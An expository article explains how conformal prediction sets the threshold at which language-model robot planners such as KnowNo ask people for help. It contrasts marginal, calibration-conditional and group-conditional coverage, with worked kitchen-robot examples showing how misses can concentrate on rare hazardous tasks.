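# Marginal and conditional coverage when robot and language-model planners ask for help

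## How a planner uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask

Many robots now take instructions in ordinary language, which is often ambiguous. For example, a person might tell a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The person means the plastic one. A robot that picks the metal bowl may wreck the microwave or start a fire, but a robot that stops to ask about every instruction is not much help. The system that chooses the robot's next action is called the planner, and in recent robots it is usually a large language model.

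Language models often assign high probability to a wrong action, so their confidence alone is a poor guide to when a planner should ask for help. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns these confidence figures, however unreliable, into a short list of candidates that contains the correct one at a rate the user sets in advance, for example 90 percent. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits the method to Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators in the 1990s. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind say they were the first to build it into a language-model planner. Their system, KnowNo, acts when the list has one entry and asks a person when it has several.

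The 90 percent is an average over all tasks. The way the planner builds its list allows the misses to be concentrated in one rare and dangerous kind of task.

### From an instruction to a list of options

KnowNo queries the language model twice. The first prompt describes the scene in text (the objects on the counter, usually identified by an object detector), gives the person's instruction, and includes a few examples from other scenes. The model generates four candidate next actions that differ in meaning, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal bowl in the microwave. The program then adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order so that no option is favored by its position.

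The fifth option, which the program adds, is sometimes the only correct one. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the kitchen has a top drawer and a middle drawer, and the person says "Put the Coke in the drawer please." The model's four options leave out the middle drawer but include the top drawer and a "bottom" drawer that the scene description does not mention. If the person wants the middle drawer, only the fifth option is correct.

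The second prompt shows the five lettered options and asks for the correct letter. KnowNo takes the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token (the unit of text that a language model predicts) and uses these five probabilities as the confidences.

Having the model choose among lettered options avoids two problems with scoring each action by the probability of its whole sentence. A sentence becomes less probable with every added word, which favors short actions over long ones, and two wordings of the same action split the probability between them. When Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole-sentence probabilities, the robot asked for help in every trial of the setting where the options varied most in length, compared with 79 percent of trials with lettered options.

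The planner then compares each option's score with a cutoff. In an invented example, the cutoff is 0.25, and the model gives 0.46 to the plastic bowl, 0.38 to the metal bowl, and 0.16 to the other three options combined. Both bowls exceed the cutoff, so they form the prediction set, the candidate actions that the planner keeps as plausible. Because the set contains two options, the robot asks which bowl the person wants. If the person had said "plastic bowl", the model might have given that option 0.93. The set would then have contained only the plastic bowl, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

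The person picks the correct action if the set contains it and otherwise halts the robot. If the correct entry is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing action. The set is empty when no option reaches the cutoff. KnowNo acts without asking only when the set contains exactly one option, so it also refers an empty set to the person, who can only stop the task. Because the five confidences sum to one, at most one option can reach a cutoff above one half, so the robot then never offers a choice.

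The cutoff therefore largely determines when the planner asks for help. Conformal prediction sets it from the model's record on tasks with known answers. Ranking the options and adding them to the set until their confidences sum to 90 percent would work if, for example, actions with confidence 0.46 were correct 46 percent of the time, but nobody can count on that.

### Setting the threshold

These planners use split conformal prediction, which sets the threshold on tasks kept separate from the data used to train the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the same procedure for image classifiers.

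1. Collect n tasks and label each with its correct action. These tasks are the calibration set.
2. Give each calibration task a nonconformity score, equal to one minus the confidence that the model placed in the correct action. A high score means that the model nearly dismissed the right answer.
3. Choose alpha, the permitted rate of misses (planner papers often write epsilon). Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up. Call this score q.
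4. For a new task, keep every option for which one minus the confidence is at most q. This is the same as keeping every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration tasks, which took about an hour and a half to label when each task had a single step. For n = 400 and alpha = 0.10, the calculation is 401 × 0.90 = 360.9, so the threshold is the 361st smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the confidence cutoff is 0.25, as in the bowl example. The planner's confidence in the correct action fell below this cutoff in the 39 calibration tasks with higher scores.

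The formula uses n + 1 because the new task counts as one more member of the group. For 400 calibration tasks, the extra 1 moves the threshold by a single place in the ranked scores, but with very few tasks it matters a great deal. With eight tasks and the same alpha, 9 × 0.90 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, and there is no ninth smallest score among eight. The method then sets q to infinity, keeps every option, and has the robot ask every time. A usable threshold at 90 percent requires at least nine tasks.

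### Why the set contains the correct action

The proof is short, and the later difficulties all arise from it. Let s₁ to sₙ be the calibration scores and s the score of the correct action in the new task. The value of s is unknown when the robot has to decide, because nobody has yet told it the correct action. Let k be the rank from step 3, and suppose for simplicity that no two scores are equal.

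The planner keeps an option exactly when its score is at most q, so the prediction set contains the correct action exactly when that action's score s is at most q. Since q is the kth smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are below s, which means s ranks among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, including s itself.

We assume that the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. The new score s is then equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it falls among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − alpha), this probability is at least 1 − alpha.

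With n = 400 calibration tasks and a target of 1 − alpha = 90 percent, using the 361st smallest score as the threshold gives coverage of 361/401, or 90.02 percent. The 360th score would give 89.8 percent. Rounding up adds less than one rank, so coverage exceeds 1 − alpha by at most 1/(n + 1) when no scores are tied. Ties can only raise coverage, so it is still at least 1 − alpha when they occur.

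Exchangeability is needed only for the claim that every rank is equally likely. Tasks drawn independently from the same population are exchangeable, and Ren and colleagues assume such draws. The assumption fails if a team calibrates the robot in a laboratory kitchen and then deploys it in a home with small children. A failure that is harder to notice occurs if someone keeps rewording the prompt until the calibration tasks come out well, because the calibration scores then overstate how well the model does on new tasks.

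The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even if the scores are random noise, the method still reaches its coverage by returning random sets that are large enough. A bad model makes the planner ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they swapped in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that favored options D and E regardless of their content. The planner still met its target, but it asked for help on 86 percent of tasks, up from 67 percent with the original model.

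The proof also doesn't depend on what the new task is, only on how its score ranks among the 401 scores. The resulting probability is called marginal coverage because it averages over the draws of both the calibration set and the new task. Other kinds of coverage average over less. With a single cutoff, easy tasks can be covered almost always and hard ones much less often while overall coverage stays at 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this score gives the smallest sets on average but "tends to undercover hard subgroups and overcover easy ones."

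### From coverage to finished tasks

Proposition 1 of Ren and colleagues connects coverage, a property of prediction sets, to task success, which a robot's owner cares about. If the set contains only the correct action, the robot performs it. If the set contains the correct action and others, the person points to the correct one. The task therefore fails only when the correct action is missing from the set, so 90 percent coverage gives a task success rate of at least 90 percent.

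Ren and colleagues give a guarantee that is a little stronger than the marginal one. The marginal guarantee averages over the calibration sets an owner might have collected, which is little reassurance to an owner who calibrates once and then runs the robot for months. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate at a stricter level than the target, chosen so that with 99 percent probability over the draw of the 400 calibration tasks, the success rate with that one calibration set reaches the target.

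A miss occurs when the set contains a single wrong action, which the robot performs, or when the robot asks for help but the set contains no correct action and the person halts it. The proposition bounds only the combined probability of these failures, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as stopping without doing the task.

Going from coverage to task success requires assumptions that the rank argument did not need, including that the person always answers correctly. If the person picks the wrong option one time in twenty and the robot asks on two tasks in three, those errors alone can lower the success rate by about three percentage points, and no calibration on the model's scores will recover the loss. Ren and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest building a model of human error into the calibration.

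The guarantee covers the planner's choice of action, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", but does not cover execution, so the robot may still drop the bowl. In kitchen trials with a real mobile robot, the planner chose correctly in 87 percent of tasks, above the 85 percent target, but the robot completed only 76 percent. The text description of the scene also has to be right, because the planner cannot recover if the detector reports a metal bowl as plastic.

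Some instructions have several right answers, such as a request for a cola when the counter has both a Coke and a Pepsi. In these cases, KnowNo scores the calibration task by the acceptable action with the highest confidence, and the guarantee becomes that the prediction set contains that action.

### Tasks with several steps

The proof above does not apply to a task with several steps, such as clearing a table, because what the robot sees at step three depends on what it did at step two, so the steps are not exchangeable. Calibrating each step separately also weakens the guarantee for the whole task. If each of five steps may miss 10 percent of the time, the task may fail up to half the time. Guaranteeing 90 percent for the whole task this way requires 98 percent at every step.

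KnowNo treats the whole task as a single data point. Each calibration task is a sequence of situations with the correct action for each, and the task's confidence is the lowest confidence that the model gave to a correct action at any step. A three-step task with confidences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.6 and a nonconformity score of 0.4. KnowNo ranks these task scores to set the threshold, as before. Whole tasks are exchangeable even though their steps are not, so the rank argument still holds.

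The robot has to decide at every step whether to ask, but the lowest confidence over a task is only available at the end. It can still apply the same cutoff, 1 − q, at each step, because the lowest of several numbers is at least 1 − q exactly when every one of them is. The correct action is therefore in every step's set exactly when the lowest confidence over the task is at least 1 − q. Combining the steps another way, such as by averaging, would not allow this separate check at each step.

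Proposition 2 of Ren and colleagues gives the same success rate for whole tasks as Proposition 1 gives for single actions, even though the calibration sequences all follow the correct path and a robot that makes a mistake reaches situations they never sampled. A robot whose set has contained the correct action at every step so far is still on the correct path, because it either acted correctly or was corrected by the person. It leaves the path only after a set omits the correct action, and the guarantee already counts that task as a failure.

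In one test, the planner directed a robot arm that sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which were given in the prompt. The target was success on 75 percent of tasks. Over 50 trials, the planner chose correctly at every step in 76 percent, and the arm finished the task in 74 percent. Without help, the planner's choices were right in only 41 percent. The robot asked for help at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials. Naively adding up confidences, with the same nominal error rate, would have made it ask at 87 percent of steps.

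The planner asks many questions, partly because a task's score is the minimum confidence across its steps. A longer task has more chances to include a low-confidence step, and one such step sets the score for the whole task. Multi-step tasks also take longer to label, with 400 of them taking about four hours.

### Planners that kept the scheme

Much of the later work tries to get the same guarantee with fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) keeps KnowNo's threshold and lowest-confidence score but fine-tunes the model, a small language model from Google called Gemma3-1B. The training adds a penalty that applies when the prediction set contains another action besides the correct one. The robot moves through a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes and chooses among six actions, such as "turn left" and "pick up". At a 95 percent target, the untuned model kept all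 six actions in the set at every step, so it always asked for help. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7 percent of steps, and adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7 percent.

Coverage in these tests was well above target, at 98.7 percent for both fine-tuned versions. With a target of 85 percent, it was 97 percent. The upper limit in the proof implies that it should have averaged about 85 percent, and a 12-point gap is too large to be chance with 400 calibration tasks. The gap may arise because the evaluation accepts any correct plan, whereas calibration scores the model against one recorded plan per task. Tied confidence scores from a very confident model could also contribute. Whatever the cause, the planner asked for help more often than its target required.

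Wang and colleagues also moved the planner to a new grid of traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars without recalibrating, and measured 98.1 percent coverage over 80 missions. This result is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it because exchangeability does not hold in the new setting.

Given accurate confidences, the threshold rule minimises the average number of options per set, but this does not always minimise the number of questions. Two sets of two options have the same average size as a set of one and a set of three, but they lead to two questions instead of one. Ren and colleagues left this problem to future work. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses it for classifiers in general, with a score designed to produce more sets of exactly one option. The score often cuts the share of sets with any other number of options by about 20 percent, with a small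 increase in average size.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) challenges the assumption that a robot can carry out the action it chooses. In its system, Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering, the options come from a trained control policy instead of a language model. The policy proposes ten possible motions, a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) describes each outcome in a sentence. A model then chooses among the descriptions, with "none of the above" as the last option, and a conformal threshold over whole tasks gives the prediction set. The robot acts if the set contains only one motion and asks if it contains several options. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

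Their score is stricter than KnowNo's when several actions are acceptable. It uses the acceptable action with the lowest confidence, so the guarantee is that the set contains *all* the acceptable ones. A robot told to put a cup in "a bin" should then ask which bin instead of guessing. The confidences are also computed differently. The model first lists what the person might mean, considering for example whether they are left-handed, then weighs those possibilities and rates the options under each. The conformal step stays the same, since it works with any score.

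With 80 calibration tasks and a target of 85 percent, the threshold is the 69th smallest score. Yuan and colleagues tested 20 ambiguous instructions for putting a cup in one of two bins with a real arm. An uncalibrated predecessor went ahead with an action that failed on 8 of the instructions, and the calibrated planner did so on 2, though the sample is small. The guarantee still requires an assumption about execution. It now depends on the simulator predicting outcomes correctly and on the descriptions being accurate, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

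*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and recording which ones succeed, so the threshold accounts for execution failures, such as a dropped bowl, as well as bad choices. This requires the robot, or a good simulation of it, to attempt the tasks, whereas KnowNo needs only a labelled list of correct actions, which a person can write without running the robot.

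## What a coverage guarantee averages over

Statisticians distinguish several guarantees that a robot's maker could all describe as "90 percent coverage". They average over different things, and a planner can meet one while falling far short of another.

Let X be everything the planner has when it chooses, namely the scene description, the instruction and the lettered options. Let Y be the correct action, C(X) the prediction set and D the calibration set. The calibration tasks the owner collects, the next task and the action the person wants are all random. The wanted action can vary because two people can give the same instruction and mean different bowls. Each guarantee holds some of these fixed and averages over the rest.

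| Guarantee | Formula | Held fixed | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − alpha | Nothing | Calibration sets, tasks, correct actions |
| Calibration-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given D) ≥ 1 − alpha, for all but a small share delta of calibration sets | The calibration set | Tasks, correct actions |
| Input-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given X = x) ≥ 1 − alpha, for every input x | The task input | Calibration sets, correct actions |
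| Group-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − alpha, for every group G on a list | The group | Calibration sets, tasks in the group, correct actions |
| Label-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given Y = y) ≥ 1 − alpha, for every action y | The correct action | Calibration sets, tasks with that correct action |

### The guarantees on one kitchen robot

Take a kitchen robot whose owner chose alpha = 0.10, and suppose that one task in twenty involves the microwave.

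Marginal coverage is an average over many owners who each collect a calibration set, compute the threshold and give the robot one task. In at least 90 percent of these homes, the prediction set contains the correct action. This average does not give the coverage for one particular robot, or for tasks involving the microwave. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges can be right for 95 percent of patients overall and for none of those under 25. This is possible whenever patients under 25 make up at most 5 percent of the total.

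Input-conditional coverage is closest to what an owner would want. It fixes the scene, the instruction and the options, for example "place the bowl in the microwave" with a metal and a plastic bowl on the counter. In 90 percent of cases with this exact input, the set must contain the bowl the person means, and the same must hold for every other input. When inputs practically never repeat, no method can achieve this with useful sets without assumptions about the tasks, as a later section explains.

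Group-conditional coverage applies to groups of tasks that the owner defines in advance using only the input, such as tasks whose instruction mentions the microwave. Within each group, the set contains the correct action at least 90 percent of the time. Coverage can still vary within a group, so in the microwave group it might be high when someone wants soup heated and low when there are two bowls to choose from.

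Label-conditional coverage holds separately for each true answer. KnowNo shuffles its options, so the letters mean nothing, and the label has to be a kind of action. One useful label is the fifth option, "an option not listed here". Among tasks where the model's other four options all miss what the person wants, the set contains this fifth option at least 90 percent of the time. The owner cannot apply this guarantee to the task in front of the robot, because nobody has yet told the robot the correct action. The guaranteed rate also differs from the chance that the robot is right when it acts without asking, much as a medical test can detect 90 percent of sick people while most of its positive results are false.

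### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Ren and colleagues calibrate for the stricter guarantee, calibration-conditional coverage, which they call "dataset-conditional". Once an owner has collected 400 tasks and computed the threshold q, the robot's coverage is fixed. It is the share of all future tasks in which the correct action scores at most q. A different set of 400 tasks would give a different threshold and a different coverage.

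The spread of these coverages follows from a counting argument. Suppose that the threshold is the kth smallest of n calibration scores and that no scores are tied. Pick a fraction c, and find the score below which a fraction c of all tasks fall. The robot's coverage is below c exactly when q lies below this point, which happens exactly when at least k of the n calibration scores do. Each calibration score falls below the point with probability c, independently of the others. So

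P(coverage < c) = P(at least k successes in n independent trials, each with success probability c).

This formula describes a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage derived from the rank argument. The marginal guarantee therefore concerns only the mean of this distribution, not its spread. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that tied scores can only shift the distribution towards higher coverage. The formula does not depend on the model's quality, so a poor planner's coverage varies no more than a good one's.

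With 400 calibration tasks and the 85 percent target of the KnowNo kitchen trials, the ordinary procedure uses the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Coverage averages 85.0 percent across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Nearly half of calibration sets give the robot less than 85 percent coverage, and about one in twenty gives it less than 82 percent. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration tasks, so halving it takes four times as many labelled tasks.

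Calibration-conditional coverage also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Suppose an owner shuffles a fixed list of 401 tasks, calibrates on the first 400 and gives the robot the last one. The tasks are exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee holds. But the first 400 tasks determine which one remains, so coverage for any calibration set is either 0 or 100 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws from one population for this result, as Ren and colleagues do.

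### The stricter threshold behind 99 percent confidence

The threshold that gives KnowNo its 99 percent confidence is at the smallest rank k for which the formula above, with c = 0.85, gives a probability of 1 percent or less. With n = 400, that rank is 357, since rank 356 gives slightly more than 1 percent.

The planner therefore uses the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. Average coverage rises to 357/401, or 89.0 percent, so an owner who wants 85 percent coverage with 99 percent confidence has to calibrate at a nominal level of about 89 percent. At most 43 of the 400 calibration tasks can score above the threshold, down from 59. The lower confidence cutoff lets more options into the sets, so the robot asks more questions.

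This margin shrinks as the number of calibration tasks grows. With 100 tasks, the same target and confidence require the 94th smallest score, which gives average coverage of 93 percent. With 4,000 tasks, average coverage of about 86 percent is enough.

If a hundred owners each calibrated a robot this way, about one at most would have a robot with long-run coverage below 85 percent, and that owner could not tell from the calibration scores. The guarantee also applies only to the long run. Over any particular hundred tasks, the observed share of successes will vary by another three or four points by chance.

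### Why the result is still an average over task types

Fixing the calibration set does nothing about the other average. For a given calibration set, the robot's overall coverage is a weighted sum:

coverage = (share of type 1 × coverage on type 1) + (share of type 2 × coverage on type 2) + …

Suppose that, with the owner's actual threshold, the set contains the correct action in 89 percent of ordinary tasks but only 10 percent of microwave tasks. If microwave tasks are 5 percent of all tasks, overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 85.05 percent. The robot meets the 85 percent target, and the owner may have a valid 99 percent assurance that it does. Calibrating on a million tasks would make the estimate of overall coverage almost exact, but the difference in coverage between task types would remain because the planner still applies one threshold to every task.

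A coverage guarantee can hold both the calibration set and the group fixed. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) proves bounds of this kind ("sample-conditional" means calibration-conditional). It first sharpens the standard bound for a single threshold. With 400 tasks, 99 percent confidence and an alpha of 0.01, the older bound allows coverage to fall 7.6 points short of the target, and the new one allows 3.7. At KnowNo's alpha of 0.15, the new bound is only slightly tighter, allowing 7.2 points against 7.6. The exact Beta calculation is tighter than both, at between 4 and 5 points.

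The bounds matter more where no exact formula is available. Duchi extends them to thresholds that vary with the input, which the method fits by predicting the score's quantile from group membership. For each group, the miss rate can exceed alpha by an amount that depends mainly on n × P(G), the expected number of calibration tasks from that group. For the microwave group this number is 20 of 400, so the allowed excess is far larger than for the whole set. Duchi gives one version with explicit constants, but for two task types and 400 calibration tasks, it allows an excess of more than 100 percentage points even for a type that makes up half of all tasks, so it guarantees nothing. A sharper version has an unspecified constant. An owner with a few hundred tasks can learn from these results how fast the excess shrinks with more data, but not how large it is. The results also apply only to the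 fitted group-specific thresholds, not to KnowNo's single threshold.

### Which guarantees imply which

Coverage guarantees that hold for each narrow set of tasks generally imply guarantees that average over those sets. If coverage is at least 90 percent for every input, it is at least 90 percent in every group of inputs and over all tasks. Group-conditional coverage implies marginal coverage if the groups do not overlap and together include every task. Label-conditional coverage for every possible correct action also implies marginal coverage.

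When groups overlap, overall coverage can be lower than the coverage within each group. Suppose a third of tasks belong only to group A, a third only to group B and a third to both, with coverage of 80, 80 and 100 percent respectively. Each group then has 90 percent coverage, but overall coverage is 86.7 percent.

Calibration-conditional coverage implies a slightly weaker marginal guarantee, because the average includes the rare calibration sets whose coverage falls below the target. If nothing else is known about the method, an 85 percent target with 99 percent confidence guarantees marginal coverage of only 0.99 × 0.85, or 84.15 percent. KnowNo's threshold does better, with marginal coverage of 89 percent.

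The reverse implications do not hold. The microwave robot above has marginal and calibration-conditional coverage but not group-conditional coverage. Group-conditional coverage does not imply input-conditional coverage either. If half the microwave tasks are requests to heat soup, with 100 percent coverage, and the other half concern bowls, with 80 percent, then microwave tasks as a group have 90 percent coverage even though the bowl requests have less.

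Label-conditional coverage can also fail where input-conditional coverage holds. Suppose that "put the bowl on the table" means the plastic bowl nine times in ten and the metal one otherwise, and that the robot's set always contains only the plastic bowl. Coverage for this input is the required 90 percent, but the set never includes the metal bowl when someone wants it. Conversely, suppose half of all tasks take place in dim light, with the same mix of correct actions as in daylight. If coverage for every action is 100 percent in daylight and 80 percent in dim light, each label has 90 percent coverage, but coverage falls short for the dim-light group and its inputs.

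None of the guarantees that average over calibration sets implies calibration-conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a deliberately useless method that keeps every option with probability 90 percent and no option otherwise. If each owner's robot instead makes this random draw only once, at calibration, every input, group and label has 90 percent coverage averaged over owners, but one owner in ten has a robot whose sets are always empty.

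Something similar can happen with full conformal prediction, which uses the same data to fit the score and to calibrate it. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score for which the method's coverage is zero on roughly a fraction alpha of all data sets, although its marginal guarantee still holds. KnowNo avoids this problem by using the split method, which keeps the two sets of data separate.

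A marginal guarantee implies group-conditional coverage if it is strict enough, as Barber and colleagues show. Marginal coverage of 99.5 percent ensures at least 90 percent coverage in any group that makes up at least 5 percent of tasks. Misses then amount to at most 0.5 percent of all tasks, so even if they all fell in one group that made up 5 percent of tasks, the miss rate there would be at most 10 percent. However, such a strict guarantee can make the planner keep many more options. With 400 calibration tasks, the threshold becomes the 399th smallest score, so the planner keeps every option at least as probable as the second-lowest confidence the model gave to a correct action in the calibration set.

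### What papers mean by "conditional coverage"

Barber and colleagues use "conditional coverage" to mean coverage at each individual input. They note that Vovk's 2012 work also treats a "very different" kind, which fixes the data and leaves the test input random. Vovk both argues that input-conditional coverage is out of reach and gives the calibration-conditional guarantee that Ren and colleagues adopt. So when a planner paper cites this work for a "conditional" guarantee, the guarantee may be conditional only on the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "training-conditional" and "test-conditional".

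*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses "conditional coverage" in another sense. Its method needs no access to a model's probabilities. It asks the model the same question several times, groups matching answers, ranks the groups by frequency and uses the rank of the correct answer as the nonconformity score. Mouzouni reports that "conditional coverage on solvable items" exceeds 93 percent in every configuration. An item counts as solvable if at least one of up to 20 sampled answers was correct. This condition depends on both the model's answers and the correct answer, so nobody can check it for a new task when deciding whether to trust the system.

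The effect is largest on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The prediction sets contained passing code for 58 of the 82 test problems, or 70.7 percent, against a target of 90 percent. For another 22 problems, none of the 20 samples passed, and leaving them out raises coverage to 58 of 60, or 96.7 percent. A high figure is close to automatic here because answers fall into two classes, pass and fail, and the calibrated set keeps the two most frequent. The set therefore contains "pass" whenever any of the 10 samples used to build it passed, and it can miss a solvable problem only if all the passing code was among the other 10 samples.

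Mouzouni describes the conditional figure as a diagnostic computed after the fact, which is fair because the figure separates problems the model cannot solve from errors in calibration. The paper's theorem is marginal, and Mouzouni acknowledges that sets may fall short on individual difficult queries. But Mouzouni also lists "a per-query guarantee" among the method's advantages over ordinary accuracy testing, and the theorem does not support that description. For the kitchen robot, the equivalent of the solvable-items figure would leave out every task in which the model never generated the right action, possibly including those in which the robot put metal in the microwave.

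## How a rare task type can fall far below the average

The microwave robot in the last section had 10 percent coverage on one type of task and still met its overall target. The guarantee allows even lower coverage. How low a type's coverage can fall depends on the permitted miss rate (alpha) and the type's share of all tasks.

### The largest possible miss rate

Let p be the type's share of all tasks, m the miss rate within the type, and r the miss rate on all other tasks. The overall miss rate is a weighted sum of the two, and marginal coverage keeps it at or below alpha:

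p × m + (1 − p) × r ≤ alpha.

The second term cannot be negative, so p × m is at most alpha. A miss rate also cannot exceed 1, which gives

m ≤ min(1, alpha/p).

Barber and colleagues use the same inequality to prove that a very strict marginal guarantee protects small groups. At an ordinary 90 percent target it gives them little or no protection:

| Type's share of tasks | Highest possible miss rate for the type | Coverage on the other tasks that still gives 90 percent overall |
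|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 100% |
| 25% | 40% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 94.7% |
| 1% | 100% | 90.9% |

If a task type makes up a share of alpha or less of all tasks, the planner can leave the correct action out of its set on every task of that type and still reach 1 − alpha coverage overall. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the boundary case for alpha = 0.1, in which the sets are always right for 90 percent of people and never right for the other 10 percent. The rarer the type, the less coverage the other tasks need to compensate. If a type is one task in a hundred, the planner can fail on all tasks of that type and still reach 90 percent overall by covering about 91 percent of the rest.

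Unless many scores are tied, calibration keeps overall coverage close to the target, so the planner misses about one task in ten however good the model is. If the model becomes more confident in the correct action on all tasks, calibration raises the cutoff until the planner again misses about one in ten. A better model can still change which tasks the planner misses.

### Counting the misses in a calibration set

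Suppose an owner collects 400 calibration tasks, 380 routine and 20 hazardous, and sets alpha to 0.10. The threshold is the 361st smallest nonconformity score. Suppose also that all 20 hazardous tasks score above it because the model assigned low confidence to the correct action each time.

There are 39 scores above the threshold. Twenty belong to the hazardous tasks and 19 to routine ones, which gives these counts:

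| Task type | Tasks | Correct action in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 380 | 361 | 95.0% |
| Hazardous | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 400 | 361 | 90.25% |

The calibration is working correctly. It uses only the ranked scores, so the threshold is the same whether the 39 highest come from hazardous tasks, routine tasks or any mixture.

A miss can be either a wrong action or a halted task, so these counts do not show whether the twenty misses on hazardous tasks were accidents or interruptions.

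The owner would have trouble noticing this. A log of 100 tasks that records only success and failure would show about ten failures, matching the promised 90 percent. About five would be on hazardous tasks and five on routine ones, but the log wouldn't distinguish them. An owner who tries the robot on 20 random tasks before trusting it has a 36 percent chance of seeing no hazardous tasks. A robot that does 20 tasks a day would face one hazardous task a day on average.

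The 39 places above the threshold also explain the alpha/p bound. Suppose hazardous tasks always score higher than routine ones. If the calibration set has 39 or fewer hazardous tasks, they all fall above the threshold and none is covered. With 40, the threshold rises to the lowest hazardous score. With 80 hazardous tasks and 320 routine ones, the 361 smallest scores include every routine task and 41 hazardous ones, so 51 percent of the hazardous tasks are covered. The bound for a type with a 20 percent share is 50 percent, and the small difference comes from rounding and the n + 1 in the formula.

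### Accurate confidences do not prevent it

Coverage on a rare task type can fall far below the average even when every confidence is exactly right, in the sense that options with confidence 0.28 are correct 28 percent of the time. The shortfall therefore doesn't require a model that is overconfident on hazardous tasks.

Take a planner that faces two types of task. In 90 percent of tasks the instruction is clear, and one option has probability 0.98. In the other 10 percent the instruction is ambiguous, and four options have probabilities 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. To find the cutoff, list the confidence that the correct action receives, from highest to lowest, with the share of all tasks in which that happens:

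| Confidence in the correct action | Share of all tasks | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 0.28 | 0.10 × 0.28 = 2.8% | 91.0% |
| 0.26 | 2.6% | 93.6% |
| 0.24 | 2.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.22 | 2.2% | 98.2% |
| 0.02 or less | 1.8% | 100% |

The running total first reaches 90 percent at a confidence of 0.28, so with a large calibration set the cutoff is 0.28. Exactly one option reaches that cutoff in every task, clear or ambiguous, so the robot never asks for help. It is right in 98 percent of clear tasks and 28 percent of ambiguous ones. Overall coverage is 91 percent, one percentage point above the target because so many scores are tied.

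With only 400 calibration tasks, the cutoff varies from one calibration set to the next. It is 0.28 in roughly six calibration sets out of ten. In about one in nine it is 0.98, and the robot's prediction set is empty for every ambiguous task. In most of the rest it is 0.26, and the robot asks about two of the four options, which leave out the right one 46 percent of the time. The stricter calibration that Ren and colleagues use would usually put the cutoff at 0.26 or 0.24 here. The robot would then ask, which is an improvement, but the options it offered would still leave out the right one in 46 percent of ambiguous tasks at 0.26 and 22 percent at 0.24.

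Improving a model on clear tasks can lower coverage on ambiguous ones. Suppose the target is 90 percent coverage, and 5 percent of tasks involve two bowls with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The rest are routine, and on these the model gives its top action a probability of 0.90 and is right 90 percent of the time. Routine tasks then supply only 85.5 points of coverage, so the cutoff has to drop to 0.45 to reach the target. Both bowls are in the set, and the robot asks for help. Now suppose a new model is 98 percent sure on routine tasks and is right 98 percent of the time. Routine tasks supply 93.1 points, which is enough to meet the target, so the cutoff rises to 0.98 and excludes both bowls. Coverage on the bowl tasks falls from 100 percent to zero, although the new model is no worse at them.

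Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, trace low coverage on some inputs to using one cutoff for both easy and hard inputs. They ran a simulation with ten possible labels and ten input features. One feature takes an extreme value in four-fifths of cases, which usually makes one label dominate, and a moderate value in the rest, where the labels are harder to tell apart. They gave some of the methods the true label probabilities to rule out model error, then searched for a slice of the inputs with especially low coverage. Even with the true probabilities, a single cutoff gave coverage well below the 90 percent target in the worst slice.

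The paper's own score adds up the probabilities of the options from the most likely down to the correct one. With the true probabilities, coverage reached the target in the worst slice too, and with probabilities estimated by a random forest it fell only slightly short. The sets were slightly larger than those from the single cutoff. The formal guarantee is still marginal, so an owner whose model is badly wrong about one type of task has no more protection in theory than with the single cutoff.

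### Why small sets put the misses on hard tasks

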